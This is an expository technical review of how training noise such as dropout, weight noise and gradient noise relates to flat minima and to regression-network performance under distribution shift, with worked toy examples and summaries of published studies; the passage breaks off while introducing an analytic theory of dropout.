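# Training noise, flat minima and performance under distribution shift in small regression networks

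## Small regression networks, four kinds of training noise and the meaning of flatness

A neural network is a function with adjustable numbers called weights. Training changes the weights step by step until the function's outputs match a set of examples. Practitioners often add randomness to this process on purpose, which is called training noise. They set parts of the network to zero at random, randomly perturb the weights, or add random numbers to the corrections that training makes, and they turn the noise off once the network is in use. *Navigating Noise* (Ferianc, Bohdal and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes training noise from noise in the data, which comes from how people collected them.

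People add training noise because it often lowers error on new data. A common explanation is that noise steers the network towards flat regions of the loss surface, where small changes to the weights barely worsen the fit, and that networks there perform better when the data change. Interest in flatness goes back to the 1990s, when Hochreiter and Schmidhuber noticed that a network in a flat minimum needs its weights only to low precision and conjectured that it would also do better on new data. Orvieto, Kersting and colleagues (2022) recount this history in *Anticorrelated Noise Injection for Improved Generalization* and add that the debate continues. Small regression networks, which predict a number rather than a category, suit the question because much of the argument can be worked out on paper.

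### The network and its valley of minima

The main case is a network with one hidden layer. Hidden unit j takes a weighted sum of the inputs, bⱼ·x, and passes it through a fixed nonlinear function s. The output adds up the results with a second set of weights:

f(x) = a₁s(b₁·x) + … + aₙs(bₙ·x)

A common choice for s is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which returns its argument when that is positive and zero otherwise. With w standing for all the weights together, and N training pairs of an input xᵢ and a target yᵢ, the squared-error loss is

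L(w) = (1/2N) Σᵢ (f(xᵢ) − yᵢ)²

Gradient descent repeats the update w ← w − α∇L(w), where ∇L is the list of first derivatives of the loss and α is a small step size. People usually compute the gradient on a random batch of examples to save time. The formulas here use all N examples at every step, so that the only randomness is the noise added deliberately.

A small network often has more weights than examples. A network with one input and fifty hidden units has 150 weights, because each unit has an input weight, a constant term and an output weight. Twenty examples put twenty conditions on these weights, so the settings that fit every example usually form a continuous surface of about 130 dimensions. A connected set of equally good settings like this is called a valley of minima. Shalova, Schlichting and Peletier (2024), in *Singular-limit analysis of gradient descent with noise injection*,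 study gradient descent near such a valley. Plain gradient descent stops where it first reaches the valley. Gradient descent with noise may keep moving along the valley after the fit is perfect, so noise can change the final network without changing how well it fits the examples.

The smallest network with a valley worth studying has two weights and the output a·b·x. It has one hidden unit and no nonlinearity. Let the target be 4x and let the inputs have a mean square of 1. The loss is then

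L(a, b) = ½(ab − 4)²

Every point on the hyperbola ab = 4 fits perfectly, including (4, 1), (2, 2) and (8, ½). Both components of the gradient, ((ab − 4)b, (ab − 4)a), contain the factor ab − 4, so they are zero on this curve. Orvieto and colleagues use a similar loss, the "widening valley" ½v²‖u‖². When u is a single number, this is the loss of the same network with a target of zero.

### Where each kind of noise enters

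The table lists the four kinds of training noise. Here p is the drop probability, ⊙ is entrywise multiplication, and ε contains a fresh, independent standard normal draw for each weight.

| Training noise | Random draw | Update |
|---|---|---|
| Dropout | A factor mⱼ for each hidden unit: 0 with probability p, otherwise 1/(1−p) | w ← w − α∇L(w; m), where L(w; m) is the loss with each aⱼs(bⱼ·x) multiplied by mⱼ |
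| DropConnect | A factor of the same kind for each weight | w ← w − α m ⊙ ∇L(w ⊙ m) |
| Weight noise | ε, scaled by σ | w ← w − α∇L(w + σε) |
| Gradient noise | ε, scaled by σ | w ← w − α(∇L(w) + σε) |

The standard description of dropout comes from Srivastava, Hinton and colleagues (2014), in *Dropout*. They kept each hidden unit with a probability typically between 0.5 and 0.8. They left the surviving units unscaled during training and shrank the weights afterwards, but they note that scaling the survivors up during training is equivalent. With that scaling, the factor multiplying each unit has a mean of 1 and a variance of p/(1−p), where p is the probability of dropping the unit. The variance is 1 when half the units drop out and 0.25 when a fifth do. Srivastava and colleagues also replaced zeroing with multiplication by normally distributed factors of the same mean and variance. On the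 MNIST set of handwritten digits (a classification task), this gave a test error of 0.95%, against 1.08% with ordinary dropout.

Wan, Zeiler and colleagues (2013), in *Regularization of Neural Networks using DropConnect*, applied the random zeros to single weights instead of units. A weight set to zero for a step is also not updated in that step, which is why m appears a second time in the update. Their original version had no scaling during training, but the table shows the scaled version, which Shalova and colleagues analyse.

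How often the factors are redrawn matters in practice. Wan and colleagues drew a new set for every training example and found that sharing one set across a batch of 128 did not regularise the network enough. Shalova and colleagues use one set for all the examples in a step. Both choices give the same loss on average, but they differ in how much the loss at individual steps varies around that average, so theory for the shared version may not describe every effect of the per-example version.

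Weight noise and gradient noise are easy to confuse because both add normal random numbers, but they do so at different steps. With weight noise, the computer adds the numbers to the weights, computes the gradient there, and applies it to the original weights. With gradient noise, it computes the gradient at the original weights and then adds the numbers to that gradient. In the small example, the true gradient at (4, 1) is zero. If weight noise shifts a to 4.1 and leaves b unchanged, the output becomes 4.1x, which is slightly too large, and the gradient is (0.1, 0.41). The computer applies this gradient to (4, 1), so the update carries information about the shape of the loss nearby. Gradient noise at the same point adds random numbers to (0, 0), and these carry no such information.

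The difference remains after averaging over many draws. Under gradient noise, the average correction is exactly ∇L(w), as if there had been no noise. Under weight noise, it is the gradient of a smoothed loss, whose value at each point is the average of the original loss over nearby points. The explicit penalty is the term that smoothing adds to the original loss. Dropout and DropConnect have their own explicit penalties. *Explicit Regularization in Overparametrized Models via Noise Injection* (Orvieto, Kersting and colleagues, 2022) makes the same distinction between noise added after a step and noise added before the gradient is computed.

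In plain gradient descent, gradient noise amounts to adding a random displacement to the weights after each step and leaving it there. If the next step removes that displacement while adding a new one, the result is weight noise. This is the "anticorrelated" scheme in the title of the other paper by Orvieto and colleagues. Subtracting the current displacement from the weights and tracking what remains gives exactly the weight-noise update. The two kinds of noise therefore differ in whether the displacement stays in the weights, which loose descriptions can obscure. Altarabichi, Nowaczyk and colleagues (2024), in *Rolling the dice for better deep learning performance*, define weight noise as Gaussian noise added to the weights in every training step, which would cover both.

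Momentum methods and adaptive methods build each step partly from earlier gradients, so noise added to the gradient affects many later steps and is no longer equivalent to noise added to the weights. Practical recipes usually also shrink the noise during training. *Adding Gradient Noise Improves Learning for Very Deep Networks* (2015) starts the variance at 0.01, 0.3 or 1.0 and reduces it in proportion to (1 + t)^−0.55, where t is the number of steps, so about 2% of the starting variance is left after a thousand steps.

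### Curvature and the perfect fit

Measures of flatness usually start from the Hessian, H, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the weights. If the weights are at a minimum and move by a small displacement d, the loss rises by about ½dᵀHd. The largest eigenvalue of H is the curvature in the steepest direction, so it determines the largest rise in loss that a small displacement of a given length can cause.

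Plain curvature is the trace of H, the sum of ∂²L/∂wⱼ² over all weights. Adding an independent random amount with standard deviation σ to each weight raises the loss by about σ²/2 times the trace, on average.

Under squared error the Hessian has a simple form at a perfect fit. Differentiating the loss twice gives two sums:

H = (1/N) Σᵢ ∇f(xᵢ)∇f(xᵢ)ᵀ + (1/N) Σᵢ (f(xᵢ) − yᵢ)∇²f(xᵢ)

Here ∇f and ∇²f are first and second derivatives of the network's output with respect to the weights. At a perfect fit every error f(xᵢ) − yᵢ is zero, the second sum disappears, and H is the average outer product of the output's gradients. (Shalova and colleagues have the same identity with an extra factor of 2, because their loss lacks the ½.) Taking the trace,

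plain curvature = (1/N) Σᵢ ‖∇f(xᵢ)‖²

At a perfect fit, plain curvature measures how sensitive the predictions are to the weights, averaged over the training inputs. It does not measure sensitivity to the inputs, and it does not cover inputs outside the training set. Inferring good performance under distribution shift from flatness therefore requires a further argument linking the two.

The identity also explains the valley. Each example contributes a rank-one matrix to the Hessian, so with twenty examples and 150 weights, the Hessian has at most twenty directions of positive curvature and at least 130 of zero curvature.

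Real training seldom reaches a perfect fit, but with ReLU units the trace formula for plain curvature holds at any level of error, though the formula for the full Hessian does not. Away from the points where a unit switches on or off, the output is a straight-line function of any one weight when the others are fixed, so the diagonal entries of ∇²f are zero.

For a·b·x, the output's gradient is (bx, ax). Since the mean squared input is 1, the Hessian in the valley has rows (b², ab) and (ab, a²). Plain curvature is a² + b², which is 17 at (4, 1) and 8 at (2, 2). The largest eigenvalue is also a² + b², because the other eigenvalue, along the valley, is zero. Random nudges of standard deviation 0.1 to both weights raise the loss by about 0.085 on average at (4, 1) and by 0.04 at (2, 2). By plain curvature, (2, 2) is the flattest point in the valley, even though the networks at (4, 1) and (2,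 2) give the same output for every x.

### Weight-relative curvature

A nudge of 0.1 is small for a weight of 4 and less small for a weight of 1. Weight-relative curvature allows for this by multiplying each second derivative by the square of its weight:

weight-relative curvature = Σⱼ wⱼ² ∂²L/∂wⱼ²

Plain curvature measures how the loss responds to nudges of one fixed size. Multiplying the curvature along each weight by that weight squared, then adding the results, measures the response to nudges proportional to the weights, such as 10% of each. In the example, this sum is a²b² + b²a² = 2a²b², which is 32 everywhere on the valley, including (4, 1) and (2, 2). Random 10% changes to both weights therefore raise the loss by about 0.16 on average at any of these points.

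The same holds for each hidden unit in a ReLU network. On an input x, an active hidden unit adds (bⱼ·x)² + aⱼ²‖x‖² to plain curvature. Doubling the unit's incoming weights bⱼ and halving its outgoing weight aⱼ leaves the network's function unchanged, but quadruples the first term and reduces the second to a quarter. Weight-relative curvature does not change, because each derivative is multiplied by its own weight and the two changes cancel. Shalova and colleagues note that weight-relative curvature is nearly the diagonal part of "relative flatness", a measure for which Petzka and colleagues proved guarantees about error on new data.

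The two measures can rank the same pair of networks differently, so a claim that a method "finds flatter minima" is incomplete without the measure used.

### Sharpness-aware minimisation

Noise is an indirect way to look for flat regions. Foret, Kleiner and colleagues (2020), in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Efficiently Improving Generalization*, made flatness the target of training. Their method, SAM, looks for the weights w that minimise

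max L(w + d) over all displacements d of length at most ρ

Sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) aims to minimize the worst loss in a small ball around the weights. Finding the true worst displacement at every step would take too much computation, so SAM approximates it by moving the weights a distance ρ in the direction of the gradient. It then computes the gradient at that point and uses it to update the original weights, so each step needs two gradient computations. Foret and colleagues found ρ = 0.05 a solid default for their image classifiers. With that radius, the worst loss in the small example is about 0.021 near (4, 1) and about 0.010 near (2, 2).

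Like weight noise, SAM computes the gradient at displaced weights and applies it to the original ones. SAM chooses the displacement instead of drawing it at random, so it is a useful comparison rather than a fifth kind of training noise. If flatness in this worst-case sense does protect a network against changed data, SAM should show the benefit, because it optimizes for that flatness directly.

### Three ways the data can change

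In-distribution error is error on new data of the same kind as the training data. Shifted error is error on data that differ from the training data, and this difference is called a distribution shift. Ferianc and colleagues train networks with noise, then switch the noise off and test them on both kinds of data. In regression, it helps to distinguish between kinds of shift. Suppose a network predicts a household's heating demand from outdoor temperature and hours of daylight.

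- **Corrupted inputs.** The thermometer develops a fault. The true relation between weather and heating has not changed, but the network receives a distorted version of the weather.
- **Inputs outside the training range.** A winter arrives that is colder than any in the training data. The readings are accurate, and the network has to extrapolate.
- **Broken correlations between inputs.** Cold days and short days came together in the training data. Then comes a warm December. Each reading is ordinary by itself, but the combination is new.

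A solution that does better under one of these shifts can do worse under another. Suppose two inputs x₁ and x₂ were always equal in training and the target is 4x₁. The functions 4x₁ and 2x₁ + 2x₂ both fit perfectly. If independent noise of variance τ² is added to each input, the mean squared error is 16τ² for 4x₁ but only 8τ² for 2x₁ + 2x₂, because using both inputs averages out some of the noise. If instead the correlation breaks, so that x₁ and x₂ vary independently with mean zero and mean square 1, 4x₁ makes no error, while 2x₁ + 2x₂ has a mean squared error of 8. If both inputs grow beyond their training range but stay equal to each other, the two functions still agree. A result about noisy inputs therefore doesn't establish how a network will perform under extrapolation or broken correlations.

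With these definitions, experiments can test two parts of the common explanation separately. The first is whether training noise leads networks to points of lower curvature, by a stated measure. The second is whether, among networks that fit the training data about equally well, those with lower curvature have lower shifted error, under a stated kind of shift. The two answers can differ. Noise might lower a network's curvature without lowering its shifted error, or it might lower shifted error in a way that has little to do with curvature.

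## The view that noise finds flat minima and flat minima withstand shift

People who hold this view accept both parts of the common explanation. A network can fit its training data at many minima, some narrow and some wide. Noise makes it hard to settle in a narrow minimum, so training ends in a wide one. The loss surface moves a little on new data, but weights in the middle of a wide minimum still have a low loss. The first part grew out of work on in-distribution error, and its extension to distribution shift is much more recent.

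### Flat minima need fewer bits

Hochreiter and Schmidhuber argued in *Simplifying Neural Nets by Discovering Flat Minima* that a network at a flat minimum should overfit less because its weights need only low precision. Their argument uses the minimum description length principle, which favours the model that takes the fewest bits to write down together with its errors, because simple models tend to do better on new data. Low-precision weights take fewer bits, so a network at a flat minimum counts as simple.

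*Flat Minima* (Hochreiter and Schmidhuber, 1997) expresses the idea as a formula. It defines a box around each acceptable setting of the weights, in which weight j can move by Δⱼ either way while the outputs stay almost the same. Describing the weights takes −Σ log Δⱼ bits, up to a constant, so a bigger box means a shorter description. The paper's algorithm lowers both the training error and this bit count. The bit count does not always follow plain curvature. For the network a·b·x, the sides of the box are proportional to 1/|b| and 1/|a|, so its area depends only on the product ab. The points (4, 1) and (2, 2) therefore need the same number of bits, although (2, 2) has less than half the plain curvature.

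They tested the algorithm on a classification task with 200 noisy examples, using ten pairs of networks with equal starting weights. Ordinary training misclassified 1.10 to 1.37 percentage points more test cases than the best possible rule, while the flat-minimum search misclassified at most 0.25 points more. In a second test, networks learned from data for 1966 to 1972 to predict whether the German share index would rise or fall, and then made predictions for 1973 to 1990. The flat-minimum search typically got more directions right than weight decay, a method that penalises large weights. But it often had a higher mean squared error, because its wrong predictions, though few, were large. This is a reason for caution in regression, which is usually judged by squared error.

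The argument also depends on Hochreiter and Schmidhuber's assumption that minima of the training error lie close to weights that fit the full relation behind the examples. A distribution shift can break this assumption, so a short description alone is not a reason to expect low error under shift.

Hinton and van Camp, in *Keeping Neural Networks Simple by Minimizing the Description Length of the Weights*, connected the same principle to noise. Adding Gaussian noise to a weight limits how much information it can carry. They gave each weight its own noise level, and training balanced the bits saved by the noise against the error it added. They tested this on a small regression problem, predicting the effectiveness of peptide molecules from 128 measurements, with four hidden units, 521 weights and only 105 training examples. The squared error on 420 test molecules, as a fraction of the error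 from guessing the mean, was 0.286 with noisy, penalised weights and 0.967 with neither noise nor penalty. Weight decay alone reached 0.317, so most of the improvement did not require noise. The solution with the shortest description had a relative error of about 1.0, no better than guessing the mean, a result that Hinton and van Camp called "a serious embarrassment" for the principle or for their way of coding the weights.

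### Batch size and sharp minima

Keskar, Nocedal and colleagues (2016), in *On Large-Batch Training for Deep Learning*, used flatness to explain why training noise improves test accuracy, an effect practitioners already knew. This noise comes from computing gradients on random batches, and it is stronger when the batches are small. Keskar and colleagues trained six image and speech classifiers, once with batches of 256 examples and once with batches of a tenth of the training set. Both versions fitted the training data well, but test accuracy was 0.2 to 5.3 percentage points lower with large batches.

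They measured sharpness as the largest rise in loss within a small box around the final weights. It was roughly 9 to 220 times as high after large-batch training as after small-batch training. The loss surface around the large-batch solutions was steep along only a small share of directions, about 5% in their example, and fairly flat along most others. They argued that gradient noise pushes the weights out of narrow basins until they reach one too wide for the noise to push them out.

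Their own results leave some doubt about whether sharpness caused the loss of accuracy. When they added data augmentation or adversarial training to large-batch training, the accuracy gap narrowed but the minima were still relatively sharp. *Train longer, generalize better* (2017) traced the gap to the number of updates, which is smaller with large batches for the same number of passes through the data. According to a survey, *Large-Scale Deep Learning Optimizations* (2021), adjusting the number of updates removed the gap completely. The batch-size experiments had therefore changed both the noise and the amount of training. They also concerned classifiers and in-distribution error.

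### How blurring favours wide minima

Training with weight noise minimises a smoothed version of the loss, and smoothing raises the loss more at the bottom of a narrow basin than at the bottom of a wide one. This argument is cleaner than one that depends on noise throwing the weights out of a basin.

If one minimum along a single weight has curvature 100 and another has curvature 1, noise with standard deviation σ = 0.1 raises the average loss by ½ × 100 × 0.1² = 0.5 at the narrow minimum and by 0.005 at the wide one. If the narrow minimum fits the data perfectly and the wide one has a loss of 0.1 without noise, this noise makes the wide minimum better, with an average loss of 0.105 compared with 0.5. Below about σ = 0.045, the narrow minimum still has the lower average loss.

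Hinton and van Camp noted that the expected squared error of a noisy network is the squared error of its average output plus the variance of its output. The variance remains even when the average output fits perfectly, but training can still lower it by moving along the valley to weights with lower plain curvature, where the output is less sensitive to the noise.

This argument is narrower than the general claim about noise. It identifies which minimum is lowest after blurring, but gradient descent also needs a downhill path to that minimum. The calculation does not apply directly to dropout and DropConnect, which have their own penalties, or to gradient noise, which does not blur the loss. For gradient noise, the view has to rely on something like Keskar and colleagues' escape argument.

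### What a displaced loss surface costs

The case for the second part begins with a picture of the loss surface sliding sideways. Let w* be a minimum of the training loss with Hessian H. Suppose that new data keep the shape of the surface but displace it by d. The old weights are no longer at the bottom, and their loss exceeds the new minimum by

½dᵀHd

A displacement of 0.1 raises the loss by 0.5 where the curvature is 100 and by 0.005 where it is 1. By this calculation, the increase is a hundred times smaller at the flat minimum.

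But new data could change the loss in a different way. Suppose that they add a fixed gradient g, so that the new loss near w* is the old loss plus gᵀ(w − w*). The new minimum is at w* − H⁻¹g, and the old weights exceed its loss by

½gᵀH⁻¹g

For g = 0.1, the excess loss is 0.00005 at curvature 100 and 0.005 at curvature 1, so the sharp minimum is now safer, again by a factor of a hundred. The same added gradient moves the bottom of the narrow basin by only 0.001 and the bottom of the wide one by 0.1. The contrast is greatest along a valley, where the curvature is zero. A fixed displacement along the valley does not change the loss, while a fixed gradient along it makes the loss fall without limit in this approximation.

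The two formulas agree whenever d = −H⁻¹g. They lead to opposite conclusions only because one holds the displacement fixed across minima and the other holds the gradient fixed. An actual change in the data may hold neither fixed. In the network a·b·x, let the target change from 4x to 4.1x. At (a, b) = (4, 1), the new gradient has length 0.41 and the nearest perfect fit is about 0.024 away. At (2, 2), the gradient is smaller, 0.28, and the nearest perfect fit is farther, about 0.035 away. The loss is 0.005 at both points because they compute the same function and so make the same errors on any data.

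So anyone making the displaced-surface argument needs a reason to think that a shift displaces flat and sharp minima by similar amounts, but its proponents tend to assume this. In *Sufficient Invariant Learning for Distribution Shift*, Kim, Lim and Song (2022) argue for training networks to find flat minima common to all groups in the training data. In their toy example, two groups have loss surfaces centred at −2 and 2 along one weight. Because they vary the width of one surface but keep both centres fixed, the example favours flatness by construction.

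### Weight averaging for unseen image domains

Cha, Chun and colleagues (2021), in *SWAD*, brought flatness into domain generalisation, the task of training on several kinds of data and testing on a kind the network has not met. They reasoned that training and test surfaces differ more under a shift than between two samples of the same data, so that flatness should matter more there. In support they proved a bound for losses between 0 and 1. With high probability, shifted error is less than the sum of three terms:

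- the worst training loss within a distance γ of the weights, as in SAM
- half the average divergence between the training distributions and the new one
- a term for the limited size of the sample

Only the first term depends on the weights. The divergence ranges from 0 to 2, so half of it reaches 1, the largest possible loss, when the distributions do not overlap. This happens if two inputs were always equal in training and then vary independently, or if every new input lies outside the training range. The bound then holds for any network, flat or sharp. Cha and colleagues also assume that the same true relation holds in all domains, and acknowledge that the sample-size term goes to infinity as γ goes to zero.

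SWAD averages the weights from every training step between the point where validation loss stops improving and the point where it clearly worsens. On photographs, sketches, cartoons and paintings, it found flatter minima than ordinary training or SAM, measured by the average rise in loss at a fixed distance from the weights. Across five image-classification benchmarks, accuracy on unseen domains averaged 66.9% with SWAD and 63.3% with ordinary training. The best competing results averaged 65.3%.

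Part of that 3.6-point gain came from longer training. Cha and colleagues tripled the number of steps on the largest benchmark, and their own rerun of ordinary training averaged 64.2%, which leaves a gain of 2.7 points. The rest is hard to credit to flatness alone, because averaging weights acts partly like combining several networks. SAM is the better test, since it optimizes for flatness without averaging weights. On the benchmark of photographs, sketches, cartoons and paintings, SAM raised in-distribution accuracy from 96.6% to 97.4%, but accuracy on unseen domains rose only from 85.3% to 85.5%, which was not statistically significant. Over all five benchmarks SAM averaged 64.5%, about the same as the rerun of ordinary training, and on one of them, TerraIncognita, it scored 43.3% against 46.1% for ordinary training.

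### A bound on shifted error through sharpness

Zou, Kawaguchi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Robust Out-of-Distribution Generalization Bounds via Sharpness*, set out to give the link a firmer theoretical basis. They divide the space of possible examples into K cells. Let ε be the most that the loss can vary within a cell, n the number of training examples, M the largest possible loss, and D the total difference between the shares of training and new examples that fall in each cell. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ,

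shifted error ≤ training error + M·D + 2ε + 3M√((2K ln 2 + 2 ln(2/δ))/n)

A shift that only moves examples around within their cells leaves D at zero, so a network whose loss varies little within cells tolerates it well. The next step is to bound ε by sharpness:

ε ≤ (r²/2Λ²)(cκ + 4r/3), where κ = ‖w‖² × trace(H)

The factor c is at most about n. Λ limits how fast the curvature of the loss with respect to the data changes inside a cell. In each cell, the training example with the highest loss must lie within r/Λ of a point where the loss is lowest. The sharpness measure κ is plain curvature times the squared length of the weight vector.

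The proof covers a ReLU network with one hidden layer, random and fixed hidden weights, and trained output weights, which is close to the small regression networks of the main case. The output is linear in the trained weights, so under squared error H depends only on the inputs and the hidden weights. Plain curvature is therefore the same for every setting of the output weights, and κ can change only through ‖w‖². For regression, the theorem favours small output weights, so calling them a flat minimum adds little.

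The guarantee is also numerically weak. The bound on ε holds with a probability that depends on the length of the input vectors. This probability is only about 0.2 in high dimensions when the squared length equals the number of dimensions, as it does on average for standardised data. Zou and colleagues used 500 examples and 1,000 cells in a synthetic classification test, which makes the last term of the first bound about 5M, five times the largest possible loss. A bound this loose cannot guarantee that a flat network will do well, though it may still identify a quantity worth measuring.

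Zou and colleagues use ridge regression as their regression example, a linear fit with a penalty (β/2)‖w‖² on the weights. A larger β increases the trace of the Hessian, and so the plain curvature of the penalised loss. But it also shrinks the weights, and κ falls, in proportion to 1/β when β is large. They fitted 50 examples, then rotated the true weight vector by an angle α to produce the shift. Test loss peaked at around 3 radians, where the vector is almost completely reversed. For β between 0 and 2, test loss rose less with a larger penalty. With β above 4, the model underfitted and did badly on both the original and the shifted data.

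Shrinkage explains this pattern without reference to the loss surface. Suppose that the true vector has length 1, the inputs are independent with unit variance, and the fitted vector is s times the original true vector. If the true vector then rotates by an angle α, the expected squared error is 1 + s² − 2s cos α. For an exact fit, s = 1, the error rises from 0 with no rotation to 4 at a full reversal. For s = ½, it rises from 0.25 to 2.25. The shrunken model does better under a large rotation because it predicts less strongly in a direction that has become wrong. This kind of shift changes the true relation between inputs and target, whereas corrupted inputs, extrapolation and broken correlations do not.

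Zou and colleagues also tested image classifiers on handwritten digits rotated by 0, 15, 30, 45, 60 or 75 degrees. For each held-out angle, they trained 24 small fully connected networks on the other five angles, using four training methods with six random seeds each. Networks with lower κ tended to be more accurate on the unseen angle. The strength of the relation is hard to judge, because they pooled the four middle angles in one plot after aligning the scales of the different methods, and they give no correlation coefficient. They describe a similar trend in 18 classifiers of tissue slides from different hospitals, and in 60 classifiers for each held-out style of the benchmark of photographs, sketches, cartoons and paintings, with sharpness computed from the last layer only.

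## The view that noise works by smoothing the fitted function

On this view, noise helps by making the network's function smoother, whatever the shape of the loss surface around its weights. Noise disturbs the inputs or hidden units during training, and the network can keep its error low only if its output changes little in response. The weights may also end up in a flatter region, but only as a by-product.

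### Noise on the inputs

The argument is simplest for noise on the inputs. Bishop (1995), in *Training with Noise is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization*, worked it out for squared error. Add to each input x a random vector ξ whose entries are uncorrelated, with mean zero and variance η². If the noise is small,

f(x + ξ) ≈ f(x) + ξ·∇ₓf + ½ξᵀ(∇ₓ²f)ξ

where ∇ₓ stands for derivatives with respect to the inputs, not the weights. Put this into the loss ½(f(x + ξ) − y)², keep terms up to second order in ξ, and average over the noise. Terms with a single factor of ξ average to zero, which leaves

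½(f(x) − y)² + (η²/2)‖∇ₓf‖² + (η²/2)(f(x) − y)Δₓf

Here Δₓf is the sum of the output's second derivatives over the inputs. The first term is the ordinary loss and the second penalises steep functions. The third can be negative, but Bishop showed that it drops out at the minimum. With enough data and a flexible enough network, the best fit without noise is the average target at each input, and noise changes this fit only by an amount of order η². The error f(x) − y, averaged over the targets at a given x, is therefore also of order η², so the third term is of order η⁴. Individual errors can still be large. (Bishop's printed formula has an extra factor of ½ in this term, which does not affect the result.) What remains is

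explicit penalty = (η²/2) × the average of ‖∇ₓf(xᵢ)‖² over the training inputs

For a straight line, the expansion is exact. Suppose the target is 4x, the mean squared input is 1 and the noise variance is 0.1. The slope that minimises the averaged loss is then 4/1.1, or about 3.64. On clean inputs, this line has a mean squared error of 0.13, compared with zero for an exact fit. The penalty helps if the inputs in use carry the same noise as in training, when the error is 1.45, compared with 1.6 for the exact fit. But it hurts extrapolation, because at x = 5, well outside the training range, the smoothed line has a squared error of 3.3 and the exact fit still has none.

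Input noise also favours some functions over others when inputs are correlated. In the earlier example of two inputs that are always equal in training, the squared gradients of 4x₁ and 2x₁ + 2x₂ are 16 and 8, so input noise selects the second. *Staying on the Manifold* (Jacobsen, Gegenfurtner and Arvanitidis, 2025) restricts the noise to directions along the surface on which the data lie, and derives a penalty on only that part of the gradient. In this example the surface is the line x₁ = x₂. Both functions have the same slope along it, so noise in that direction would not favour either. The preference for 2x₁ + 2x₂ therefore comes entirely from noise that pushes the inputs off the line. This preference helps when inputs are noisy but hurts if the correlation breaks.

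The second-order expansion is no longer reliable when the noise is larger. *On the Inherent Regularization Effects of Noise Injection During Training* (2021) shows that, in the limit of many noise draws, training with Gaussian noise is equivalent to solving a noise-free problem with a weighted penalty on squared weights and a different activation function. The noise therefore changes the model as well as adding a penalty.

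### Noise on the hidden units

Camuto, Willetts and colleagues (2020), in *Explicit Regularisation in Gaussian Noise Injections*, extended the analysis to independent Gaussian noise on every layer except the output. For squared error, the main part of the explicit penalty is

½ Σₖ σₖ² × the average of ‖Jₖ(xᵢ)‖²

where σₖ² is the variance of the noise at layer k. Jₖ is the Jacobian from that layer to the output, meaning the derivatives of the output with respect to each unit in the layer, and ‖Jₖ‖² is the sum of their squares. Layer 0 is the input, so its term is Bishop's penalty.

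In the one-hidden-layer network of the main case, the derivative of the output with respect to hidden unit j is that unit's output weight aⱼ. Noise on the hidden units therefore adds a penalty of exactly (σ₁²/2) Σ aⱼ², which is weight decay on the output weights. With ReLU units, training can halve aⱼ and double the incoming weights bⱼ, which lowers the penalty without making the function smoother. Additive noise on hidden units is therefore an imperfect way to smooth a function unless something else limits the incoming weights.

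The formula leaves out a remainder made up of higher-order terms. Camuto and colleagues measured this remainder in six-layer networks with 256 units per layer, on Boston house prices (a regression task) and small photographs. The main penalty was larger than the remainder at initialisation, for noise variances from 0.1 to 4, and stayed larger through the first 100 training steps, but this covers only the start of training.

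A penalty on derivatives is larger for high-frequency functions, because differentiating a wave scales its amplitude in proportion to its frequency. The mean squared slope of sin(2πrx) is 2π²r², so for waves of the same amplitude, the penalty is a hundred times as large at frequency 50 as at frequency 5. But the penalty applies only at the training inputs, so a function can still oscillate between widely spaced examples if its slope is small at the examples.

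To test this, Camuto and colleagues trained six-layer ReLU networks to fit sums of sine waves with frequencies from 5 to 50. They compared training without noise, training with noise of variance 0.1 on every layer but the last, and training with the explicit penalty in place of noise. Over ten runs, the networks trained with noise learned functions with weaker high-frequency components than those trained without it. This supports the mechanism but doesn't establish that smoothing lowers error, because the target contained high frequencies and a network that left them out was missing part of the signal.

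The smoothing was also uneven across layers. By the chain rule, a late layer's derivatives appear in the Jacobians of all the layers before it, so noise throughout the network penalises late layers more often than early ones. In the same six-layer networks, the weight matrices were progressively smaller towards the output when training included noise, but showed no such pattern without it.

### Dropout's penalty and its randomness

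In the main network with squared error and drop probability p, averaging over dropout's random factors gives the explicit penalty

(p/(2(1−p))) × the average over examples of Σⱼ aⱼ²s(bⱼ·xᵢ)²

Each term is the squared contribution of one unit to the output. Halving aⱼ and doubling bⱼ leaves this term unchanged in a ReLU network, so the network cannot reduce the dropout penalty by rescaling its weights this way, as it can with additive noise. If two units contribute 5 and −4 to an output of 1, the sum of squares is 41. If each contributes ½, the sum is 0.5. Narrow spikes in a ReLU network usually depend on large contributions that cancel, which dropout penalizes heavily.

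The penalty describes only the noise's average effect. Each training step uses one random draw, which also makes the updates noisy. Wei, Kakade and Ma separated the two effects in language models, which classify by predicting the next word (*The Implicit and Explicit Regularization Effects of Dropout*, 2020). They averaged the loss over k dropout draws for each example before computing the gradient. This leaves the expected loss, and therefore the explicit penalty, unchanged, but divides by k the variance that dropout adds to the updates.

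In recurrent networks trained on two small text collections, performance on held-out text worsened as the number of dropout draws, k, increased, though even with 32 draws it stayed better than without dropout. The penalty alone cannot explain this decline, because it does not depend on k. Wei and colleagues then restored the lost randomness by computing the gradient under two independent draws, scaling the difference to the missing variance and adding it to the update. Performance returned to the level of ordinary dropout.

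They also replaced dropout with a formula for its penalty. On Penn Treebank, a collection of about 900,000 words and symbols, the best perplexity (a measure of prediction error, where lower is better) was around 120 without dropout and 73.8 with it. Using the penalty alone gave 84.5, and adding matching gradient noise gave 73.0. About three quarters of dropout's improvement therefore came from the penalty, and the rest from the gradient noise.

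Whether the randomness helped depended on the amount of data. On WikiText-103, which is more than a hundred times as large, it no longer did: a Transformer reached a perplexity of 23.4 with ordinary dropout and 23.1 with two or four draws. On a fifth of that data, perplexity was worse with four draws (47.4) than with one (46.1). Small regression problems have little data, which suggests that the randomness could matter there too.

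The dropout penalty for language models gives extra weight to words that are plausible but uncertain under the model. When Wei and colleagues weighted all words equally, the best perplexity was 108.8, close to the 112.0 from an ordinary penalty on squared weights. Squared error with a single output has no such weighting, so regression lacks part of what makes dropout effective in language models.

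The randomness does not always help, either. In *Asymmetric Heavy Tails and Implicit Bias in Gaussian Noise Injections*, Camuto, Wang and colleagues (2021) studied the corresponding effect of Gaussian noise on hidden units. They found that this noise makes the gradient noise lopsided and prone to extreme values, which biases training and degrades performance. For that kind of noise, training with the penalty alone would work better.

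### Dropout and correlated hidden units

Mori and Mignacco (2025), in *Analytic theory of dropout regularization*, analysed a network with one hidden layer trained on squared error, which is close to the main case. The targets are the outputs of a fixed "teacher" network with M hidden units, plus random label noise of variance σ². A "student" network with K hidden units is trained on these targets, with a new example at every step. The hidden units use a smooth S-shaped function instead of ReLU, and the output weights stay fixed. When the number of inputs is very large, a small set of differential equations describes training exactly.

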